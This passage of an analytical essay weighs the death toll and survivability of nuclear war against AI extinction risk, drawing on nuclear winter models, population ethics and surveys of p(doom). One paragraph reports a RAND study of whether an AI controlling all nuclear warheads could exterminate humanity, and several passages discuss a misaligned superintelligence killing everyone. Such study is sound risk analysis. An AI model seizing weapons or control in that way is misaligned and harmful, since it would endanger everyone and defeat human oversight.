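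Forest fires offer some evidence that soot, once high enough, keeps rising as the sun warms it, a process both sides model. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere this way and stayed there for months. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the air, 1/250 of the amount in Xia's smallest scenario, and they burned trees rather than cities.

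Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons design laboratories generally doubt it. He attributes this partly to institutional interest, because the prospect of nuclear winter makes a first strike look suicidal even if the enemy never fires back. His history of the dispute is useful, and he accepts that criticism of the civilian scientists is often well founded. But we can't learn how much of a modern city would burn from a laboratory's interests, and people who want disarmament also have a reason to favor predictions of severe cooling.

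The National Academies committee did not choose between the two camps. It ran no models of its own and did not review radioactive fallout. It accepted that nuclear war would do severe environmental harm, but judged that the uncertainty grows at each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It considered the uncertainty greatest about how fires and people would behave. Past urban fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed, and little is known about how rubble burns.

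The United Nations has appointed a scientific panel to study the same questions, its first such effort since 1988. The panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes the panel's budget as extremely tight. The panel met in Geneva in September 2026, and its final conclusions could raise or lower the estimates below.

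Until then, combining the two largest scenarios gives a rough middle estimate. Xia's full-scale war produces about 34,000 tonnes of soot per weapon. Suppose a large war used the National Academies' 2,000 warheads, with half hitting cities and the rest hitting missile silos and other military targets that contain little to burn. At the same rate, the 1,000 warheads that hit cities would produce about 34 million tonnes of soot. That is close to the fourth row of the table, in which 31% of the population has no food, or about 2.6 billion of today's 8.3 billion people.

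This estimate relies on Xia's soot and trade assumptions, so it could easily be too high. It could also be too low, since the two sides could fire more weapons or aim more of them at cities. It does show that 5 billion deaths is at the severe end of the range. If the toll were 2.6 billion, and only people alive today counted, a policy that cut extinction risk by 10 percentage points would break even at about 32 points of added nuclear risk instead of 17.

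### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

Even in the worst row of the table, well over a billion people still have food at the end of the second year. That number would probably fall afterward, because harvests are lowest in the third and fourth years. But extinction would require every group of survivors in every country to die, including those with stored food, fisheries or mild coasts.

Some places would fare much better than others. In the 150-million-tonne scenario, the available food calories fall by about 99% in the United States, Russia, China and France, but by 65% in India. Australia could still feed its people, because wheat would supply almost half of their calories once trade stopped, and its spring wheat yields would fall little or even rise. New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*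 examines which crops New Zealand should grow if a nuclear winter came and all its trade stopped, even with Australia. Countries like Australia and New Zealand might still face large numbers of refugees, and they import much of the fuel and machinery their farms depend on.

A RAND Corporation team examined whether an AI that gained control of all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads could use them to wipe out humanity. The team concluded that it most likely could not, according to *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) by Michael Vermeer, who led the work. Humans are too numerous and scattered for explosions to reach them all. The warheads could not irradiate all the world's farmland, and even if they burned the places with the most fuel, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer wrote that a few thousand people could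 eventually restore the species, and that a disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive.

This is good evidence that s is small, because the team assumed a deliberate attempt at extinction, which would not be the aim of a war between states. But the team said only "most likely", without giving a probability, and the dinosaur comparison shows only that a nuclear winter would be milder than one particular disaster. The team also analysed nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change one at a time, whereas a real war might also involve biological weapons, or leave the survivors too weak to withstand a later pandemic. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* similarly concludes that nuclear war "appears unlikely to bring about extinction directly".

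In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. His figure for extinction alone would be lower. He thought that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably come through a nuclear winter. Dividing his estimate by the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the same century gives s, the share of such wars that end in existential catastrophe. If the chance of war is 5%, s is 2%, and if it is 20%, s is 0.5%.

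The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked specialists in the various risks to estimate the chances that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe or extinction by 2100. It also asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over shorter periods. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median answers were as follows.

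| Group | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |

The last column is the closest thing to a published estimate of s, but it divides one median by another, which does not give the median forecaster's view of s. The figures apply only to wars that kill more than 800 million people, so the chance for smaller wars must be lower. People are also bad at judging very small probabilities, and nobody can check these forecasts against a record of past nuclear wars. The specialists know more about nuclear weapons, but no published model shows a nuclear winter killing everyone, which is some reason to doubt their higher figure. That figure may reflect a general allowance for the unknown, and some allowance is reasonable.

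### Would the survivors rebuild?

Survival is only the first condition in Yudkowsky's argument, which also needs humanity to recover.

In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within a generation or so. She thought extinction extremely unlikely if half of the world's population died but buildings and the climate were unharmed, very unlikely if 90% died amid heavy damage and a nuclear winter or something like it, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died. She reasoned that even hundreds of thousands of survivors would inherit stores, tools and knowledge, and would live in many separate groups, most of which could fail without humanity going extinct.

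This argument is weakened by the fact that the groups would not fail independently. A ten-year winter, a pandemic or a shortage of seed would strike many of them at once, so the number of groups gives less protection than it seems to. The argument also covers only the first few decades and leaves open whether the survivors would rebuild an industrial economy.

There are good reasons to think humanity would recover. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would not have to invent it again. They would have domesticated crops, books, scrap metal and examples of working machines. Hiroshima was a busy city again within a few decades, but it had help from the rest of Japan and later from the world economy. Survivors of a global war might have no such help unless countries such as Australia kept their industry.

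The best-known reason to doubt that humanity would recover is that survivors might lack the fuel to industrialise again. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. William MacAskill, who drew on Rodriguez's research for his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), treats this as a serious threat to recovery. Survivors might use wood, hydroelectric power or the remaining coal, but nobody knows whether any society could industrialise that way. The problem matters most if the war destroys industry everywhere, and much less if one industrial country survives.

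### Open societies and values

A civilisation can recover its population and factories and still be worse than it was before. Some critics of Yudkowsky's argument expect no open society to survive a nuclear war. They imagine hungry populations under military rulers, and see little point in preserving humanity in that state. Others reply that this claim is unsupported, and that neither world war ended civilisation or freedom everywhere.

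Models of harvests after a nuclear war give mixed evidence on whether democracy would survive. In the scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, the wealthy democracies of the Northern Hemisphere lose nearly all their food, but so do Russia and China. This weakens the fear that a Chinese dictatorship would dominate the world afterwards, at least if the nuclear winter is that severe. Australia and New Zealand fare best, and both are stable democracies, though they might not remain so if they had to ration food, turn away refugees and defend themselves. The National Academies committee lists panic, mass displacement and the curtailment of civil liberties among the likely effects of nuclear war.

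In a smaller war, countries outside it might keep their governments and much of their food, and the greater danger would be who became dominant afterwards. We can't tell from history which way values would move. West Germany and Japan became democracies after the Second World War, but Russia's civil war helped to produce a dictatorship that lasted for seventy years. These effects all count towards D, the lasting damage from a war that humanity survives. The earlier example set D at 5% of the value of the future, which is a guess that nobody can improve on much at present.

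### Would the war only delay the danger from AI?

A rebuilt civilisation would presumably learn to make computers again and might then build superintelligence. If so, a nuclear war would only postpone the danger from AI. One online critic of Yudkowsky's argument imagined humanity deciding again, after two thousand years, whether to allow AGI, and asked what the point would have been.

Someone who counts only present lives can disregard a disaster centuries after the war, because the survivors and their children would already have lived out their lives. Someone who also counts future generations would value two thousand more years of human life highly, but far less than a future lasting millions of years. That person has to consider whether the survivors would handle AI better or worse than people would have without the war.

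Let r be the chance that the rebuilt civilisation goes extinct through AI. The previous section used p₁ for the chance of extinction by AI under an enforced halt with no nuclear war. The world without a war must also face superintelligence eventually, so the delay is not in itself a cost of the war. If r equals p₁, the survivors are no worse off in terms of AI risk. If r is higher, the war does extra damage of about (r − p₁) × E. If r is lower, the reduced risk offsets some of the war's harm.

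Even a moderate gap between r and p₁ greatly lowers the nuclear risk worth accepting. Suppose that p₁ is 20%, r is 50%, there is a 1% chance that nobody survives the war, and the lasting damage is a thousandth of E. The loss from the war is then about 31% of the loss from extinction. A halt that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would break even if it raised the risk of nuclear war by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 9 percentage points when r and p₁ are equal.

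There are reasons to expect r to be the higher of the two. AI safety research would probably stop, and survivors might lose most of its findings. Poor and hostile states would find it hard to agree on another halt, and unused nuclear weapons would remain. A limited war also might not delay AI much. If some powers kept their chip factories, fear of the next war could drive them to build military AI faster than before.

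On the other hand, a full-scale war would probably destroy the handful of factories that make advanced chips, and replacing them could take generations. People might use that time well. Survivors of a war that began over a datacentre might also refuse for a long time to build one. But they could equally conclude that the attempt to halt AI, rather than AI itself, had caused the catastrophe, since the war would have killed billions of people and AI would not have caused any similar loss of life.

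The objection is strongest against Yudkowsky. If the survivors rebuild computers without learning more than people know today about how to make superintelligence safe, then in his view they have almost no chance in the long run. The viable population he wanted to preserve would reach the stars only if it solved a problem that a richer civilisation had failed to solve. He can reply that a small chance is better than none, and that is enough to rank extinction as worse than nuclear war. But if the survivors' chance is so small, the war is a much greater loss, and people should accept less risk of it.

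### Ranges for deaths and survival

One weapon on a city would probably kill hundreds of thousands of people, since the hundred small weapons in Xia's first scenario kill an average of 270,000 each. A regional war would kill between about 30 million people, if it caused little cooling and trade continued, and more than 2.5 billion. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia would kill between a few hundred million people and about 6.6 billion, or 80% of the present population. For that war, 2 to 3 billion deaths is a reasonable working estimate, and 5 billion is a reasonable severe case.

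Estimates of direct deaths are fairly reliable for a given number of weapons and set of targets. Estimates of famine deaths are much less reliable, and could be wrong by a factor of ten if the critics are right about soot or if countries kept trading. The calculation should therefore be tested with more than one death toll.

For a full-scale war, s can defensibly range from 0.1% to 7%, with 1% as a working value. The upper end comes from the nuclear specialists in the tournament, and the lower end reflects that there is no known way for such a war to reach everyone. For a regional war, s should be well below 0.1%, because even in the most severe model, most of the world still has food. These figures are judgements, and the range is wide enough to matter. If lasting damage is a thousandth of E, raising s from 0.1% to 7% lowers the break-even risk of war for averting 0.1 percentage points of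 extinction risk from 50% to about 1.4%. The figures for s also exclude anything that might go wrong for the survivors later, and r and D are even more uncertain.

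## How much worse than nuclear war is extinction?

Judged by deaths alone, extinction is less than twice as bad as a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people. Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse must be counting something besides deaths. Philosophers disagree about what else matters and how much, and their answers determine how much nuclear risk a given reduction in extinction risk can justify.

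### Parfit's three outcomes

Most of the modern discussion goes back to two pages at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

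With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and extinction would kill another 83 million. Parfit's answer therefore depends on how long human history could last, not on the number of dead. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, he wrote, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Extinction would end this history near its beginning, whereas a war that left survivors would interrupt it.

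Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all the happy lives that could have followed. The other group cares little about sums of happiness and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. To them, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. His example was ethics without religion, which he thought people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

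The conclusion depends on the survivors recovering and having a long, good future. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, applied the comparison to present-day nuclear war and quoted a warning that if global civilisation failed, humanity's long-term viability would be at stake. In that case, a war that killed 99% of people would already cause some of the loss that Parfit attributed to killing the last 1%. In the debate about nuclear deterrence, the philosopher McMahan (1986) wrote that Cold War arguments over whether it was better to be "red or dead" were too narrow, perhaps above all because they ignored what a nuclear war would do to people not yet born. Concern for future people is therefore a reason to avoid nuclear risks as well as AI risks.

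### Astronomical numbers

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built on Parfit's thought to argue that reducing existential risk should be a global priority. He defined existential risk as the risk of extinction, or of any other disaster that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he put that potential at a minimum of 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, a figure he called conservative. By this estimate, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation, which very few other good causes could match.

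Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, made the argument more general. Strong longtermism is the claim that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin in roughly a century. To defend it they estimated how many people might still live:

- 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth at about 10 billion lives a century and lasts a million years, as a typical mammal species might
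- 10²⁷, if it settles the solar system
- 10³⁶, if it settles the Milky Way
- 10⁴⁵, if it settles the Milky Way and most of the inhabitants are conscious computer programs

They stressed that the largest scenarios dominate the expected number of future people. Being 50% sure that there will be no future people only halves that number, while a 0.01% chance of settling the galaxy adds 10³² to it. (Whether such small chances deserve so much weight is disputed in the literature on fanaticism.) They also claimed that strong longtermism still holds under several plausible changes to its ethical assumptions, including some about the value of creating new people.

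Even the smallest estimate, 10¹⁴ lives, makes extinction 20,000 times as bad as a war that kills 5 billion people, as long as humanity is certain to survive the war. But if there is a 1% chance that nobody survives, extinction is at most 100 times as bad as the war, and raising the estimate to 10⁴⁵ lives changes the ratio very little. A longtermist can still accept a good deal of nuclear risk to prevent extinction, but the larger estimates justify almost no additional risk.

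Greaves and MacAskill include in their count non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, which raises another difficulty, specific to AI. An AI that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy. If such machines were conscious, lived well, and counted as successors of a sort, extinction by AI would destroy less value than extinction by an asteroid. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned superintelligence to fill the universe with things of no value. He may be right, but this is a further assumption, and someone who gives it only even odds should reduce their estimate of the future value lost by up to half.

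### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. In the main study, 1,251 British participants each saw one of five versions of his question. The plain version offered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They dropped the word "peace" because it has pleasant associations, left the cause open, and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. About 83% of the people who saw this version ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Of those people, only 23% said the difference between 80% and 100% was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80%.

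The other versions tested possible explanations for this result. One replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them. Both changes should make the immediate victims less vivid. In a third version, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, they read that survivors would recover and live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way".

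The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans. They also ran the plain and excellent-future versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who prioritise existential risk |
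|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Every change raised the share, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people feel for the victims and neglect the long term, and that more of them might agree with Parfit if they thought about it more. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with him, which fits the second conclusion.

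The excellent-future version is weaker support than 77% suggests, because it guaranteed recovery and a wonderful world, and also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People who accept Parfit's conclusion on those terms accept his reasoning but may not believe his premises. In an earlier survey by the same team, Americans expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The 86% in the last column comes from just 28 people recruited through effective altruism channels. Their answers still differ greatly from the public's, and people who work on these risks should not treat Parfit's answer as obvious when they address everyone else.

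Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66% and 70% of American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The median American put its probability at 5%, but thought the probability would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. Some Americans then took a short course in expected value. Most could do the calculations afterwards, but their priorities did not change. They may have had trouble applying the method to extinction, or their priorities may not have been based on such calculations. When asked why extinction would be bad, people gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying.

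### Lives that never begin

Many people who choose the first step may do so because they hold a person-affecting view, rather than because they neglect something. On this view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived in the year 3000 never exist, so there is nobody for whom their absence is worse. The view fits the common intuition that a couple wrongs no one by choosing not to have a child who would have been happy. In Schubert's first survey, Americans were nearly neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

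On the strict version of this view, the step from peace to Parfit's 99% war is 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. Timing could shrink the gap between extinction and a nuclear war further. If the war came in five years and AI would otherwise have killed everyone in thirty, the war's victims would lose 25 years of life.

Parfit's best-known objection is the Non-Identity Problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations they change which people exist. Suppose a government chooses a cheap source of energy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. The victims would never have lived under the safer policy, so if their lives were worth living, the choice wasn't worse for any of them. Almost everyone thinks there is something wrong with that choice, but it is hard to explain what on a strict person-affecting view.

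But the obvious alternative, adding up the value of all lives, also has a problem. It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than billions of excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid both problems and admitted that he had not found one. Neither side can therefore claim that the other has made a simple mistake, and it makes sense to give both views some weight when billions of lives depend on the choice.

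Milder person-affecting views give people who don't yet exist some weight, but less than people who do. These views hardly help critics of longtermism. If a future life counts for a thousandth of a present one, 10¹⁴ future lives still count as much as 100 billion present ones, about twelve times the number of people alive. The weight would have to be closer to a millionth for future lives to become a minor part of the total, and few people who give future lives any weight would go that low.

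### Projects and cultures

Some philosophers think extinction is bad mainly for reasons unrelated to the number of unborn people. One is that it would cut short the sciences, institutions, languages and attempts at justice that earlier generations handed on in the hope that somebody would continue them. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), imagined that everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He thought people would lose interest in much of what they do, since finding a cure for cancer or writing a history means less if nobody will come after. Schubert's sterility version describes nearly the same situation, and in Britain it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

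These losses make extinction worse than its death toll alone, even if unborn people have no claim to exist. But they do not grow with the number of people the galaxy could hold. The loss of a language is the same whether a million or a trillion people might have spoken it later. Parfit's second group, who care about future achievements, would count the loss as greater, but they too could doubt that the ten-billionth century of art would add as much as the next one.

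A full-scale nuclear war would also destroy many of the same things, burning cities, universities and archives across the northern hemisphere and possibly ending many languages and traditions for good. Unlike extinction, it would leave people to inherit what remained. How much that is worth is a matter of judgement, and any number for it is only an illustration.

### If the danger never ends

The long-future argument assumes that a humanity that survives the present danger will go on for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad attacks this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, and he does so while granting his opponents expected value reasoning and the value of future lives. His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same probability *r* of extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability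 (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives

expected value of the future = *v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 0.1% a century, this is 999 centuries' worth of value. At 20% it is only four.

Cutting this century's risk then gains much less than people expect. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and someone halves it for this century only. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 90%, and surviving it is worth five centuries, this one and an average of four more. The gain is 10% of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk is 2% in every century, halving it for this century gains 1% of fifty centuries, which is also half a century. So a reduction of one percentage point is worth a tenth as much to someone who thinks the standing risk is 20% as to someone who thinks it is 2%.

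The pessimist's case for reducing risk remains weak even if later centuries are more valuable. When Thorstad lets their value grow with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from a starting point of 20%, is still worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. In the simple model, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever would add only about half a century's worth of value. In a follow-up, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argued that leading models inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. One reason is that calculations like Bostrom's credit a small cut in risk with a share of the whole future. Making this century safer does not make later ones safe, and if those stay dangerous, most of the 10¹⁶ people will never live.

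The challenge is hardest to answer for the people most worried about AI. If humanity is in great danger now because its technology is so powerful, they have to explain why it will be safer later, when its technology is even more powerful. With 10 billion lives a century and a lasting extinction risk of 20% per century, extinction today would kill the 8.3 billion people alive and prevent about 40 billion expected future lives. That total is less than ten times the toll of a war that kills 5 billion. With a lasting risk of 50%, it is less than four times the toll. As the risk in every century approaches 100%, the expected number of future lives approaches zero, leaving only the people alive today in the comparison.

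An indefinite halt has the same problem. People would still know how to build AI, and chips and training methods would keep improving unless governments stopped that too. If each century of enforcement carried a 20% chance that someone evaded it and built a misaligned superintelligence, the halt would protect about four centuries on average, not a billion years. It would also add some nuclear risk in each of those centuries.

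The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. Thorstad illustrates why the length of the period matters with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, survival is worth a great deal of effort. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

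His figures show that the pessimist needs the perilous period to be short and the risk after it to be close to zero. If the risk is 20% a century and later drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries when the perilous period lasts two centuries, but 0.4 of a century when it lasts twenty. If the later risk is 0.01% instead, the value for a two-century period rises to 160 centuries.

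Thorstad considers three reasons to expect extinction risk to fall sharply and finds none of them good enough. The first is that humanity may grow wiser, but he sees no trend strong enough to cut risk many times over. The second, argued by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will spend more on safety, much as they eventually clean up pollution. Thorstad answers that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. The third is space settlement, which he does not think would help in time, because a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

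He sets aside a fourth reason, that AI might end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This reason matters most here. *Duration of the time of perils*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists arguments that the researcher Carl Shulman gave in 2022. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If humanity crosses the threshold of superintelligence only once, well or badly, then most of the danger does lie in one period.

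This is a good reply for people who, like Yudkowsky, expect a single decisive event. It also commits them to more than a halt, because a halt only extends the perilous period unless it leads to a safe superintelligence or some other lasting protection. Shulman's permanent AI police would also have to be benign, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny.

The reply matters even if it is uncertain. For someone who gives it a 10% chance of being right, and expects 10¹⁴ future lives if it is, 10¹³ expected lives are still at stake, 2,000 times the toll of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people. Thorstad's challenge therefore reduces the future to a modest size only for people who think a short time of perils is extremely unlikely, or who refuse to let small chances of a vast future decide the matter.

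### Close and lopsided valuations

The table below compares these views for a war that kills 5 billion people and has a 1% chance of leaving no survivors. For each view, it gives the largest increase in nuclear risk, in percentage points, that a one-point reduction in extinction risk could justify. The tenfold figure for projects and cultures is only an illustration.

| What counts | Loss from extinction, in present lives | Nuclear risk justified by one point averted |
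|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 8.3 billion | 1.6 points |
| Future lives too, with 20% risk in every century | 48 billion | 9 points |
| Present lives, projects and cultures, at ten times present lives | 83 billion | 14 points |
| 10¹⁴ future lives, each at a thousandth of full weight | 108 billion | 18 points |
| 10¹⁴ future lives at full weight | 100 trillion | nearly 100 points |
| 10⁴⁵ future lives at full weight | 10⁴⁵ | 100 points |

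The trade-off is close only in the top row. In the bottom rows, a policy that adds two percentage points of nuclear risk has to reduce extinction risk by only a fiftieth of a percentage point to break even, and a sceptic who puts the danger from AI at a few per cent could find a reduction of that size plausible.

The last two rows depend heavily on whether anyone survives the war and how well humanity does afterward. The 100 points would fall to about 17 if the war also made the rest of human history 5% worse, or to about 14 if the chance that nobody survives were 7%, as nuclear specialists' forecasts imply. A large future also makes mistakes more harmful. If enforcement backfired and raised the risk of extinction by a fiftieth of a point, people who count future lives in full should give that harm as much weight as the benefit of a cut of the same size.

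Extinction is still worse in every row of the table, so Yudkowsky's ranking does not depend on longtermism. The ranking fails on a few views not included in the table. Someone who cares only about suffering might prefer a quick and painless extinction to years of famine, and someone who expects most future lives to be miserable might not want humanity to continue. In Coleman's surveys, 6% to 9% of participants said extinction within a century would be good, and another fifth to a quarter called it neither good nor bad.

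## How should an uncertain estimate of AI doom enter the comparison?

A person's values determine how much nuclear risk they can justify accepting to avert each percentage point of AI extinction risk. How many points a policy can avert depends partly on p(doom), estimates of which range from under 1% to over 99%. These estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

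### What the estimates refer to

Yudkowsky's figure is among the highest. He told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book sets no date, and its prediction is conditional, as it was in TIME, on somebody building superintelligence with roughly present methods. Soares more mildly called extinction "the most likely outcome" in a September 2026 wire story carried by Scripps News.

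Well-known estimates of AI doom from people who build AI are mostly between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10% to 25%, but for the chance of something going very wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could leave many people alive. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate and one from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Another pioneer, Geoffrey Hinton, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as the International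 Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported.

Some insiders give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time frame, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving also appears in interviews with current and former laboratory staff by Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers admit their sample is unrepresentative, because they approached people through their own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her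 because a laboratory pays her.

At the other end, a reviewer who found the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak, but still thought the danger serious, estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and a further 8% or so that people use AI to do the same.

Surveys give medians for larger groups. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers its 2023 round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes AI Impacts' December 2024 round, published in September 2026. The table also includes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a later expert panel from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and a poll of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk.

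| Group | Outcome | Period and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No time limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No time limit | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
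| Expert panel | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | By 2100, if AI advances rapidly by 2030 | 10% |
| Leaders in existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% |

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients answered. Their mean estimate was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

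The AI Impacts estimates may need adjusting before they go into the formula for break-even risk, because the survey question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which might leave billions of people alive under the control of machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a process capable of wrecking global institutions would still need some further way to kill all the survivors, because humans are so widely dispersed. If half of a 10% estimate refers to disempowerment, someone who counts only present lives should enter about 5% for extinction and add a smaller loss for the other 5%. Someone who cares mainly about the long future may treat the two outcomes as almost equally bad and keep the 10%.

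Wording affects the answers too. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was even wider in the previous round, at 69 years. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took the doomers' perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three wordings of the extinction question all gave medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. That addresses the concern about wording better than it addresses Dietterich's objection, since all three versions asked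 about extinction.

Agreement on 10% is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports on 241 AI models, which were presumably trained on the published polls and may only be repeating them. People who answer surveys can also repeat earlier polls. The average also depends on who chooses to answer. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject averaged about 50% beforehand, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

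### Why near certainty is hard to justify

Nobody has a tested theory of how alignment changes as AI systems become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on analogies instead. They compare alignment to space probes, whose defects often show up only after launch; nuclear reactors, which can escape control faster than operators can react; and computer security, where defences must withstand an intelligent attacker. Kraus accepts that these comparisons are informative but shows that others are easy to find. For example, nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI has so far developed largely from fairly harmless chat assistants.

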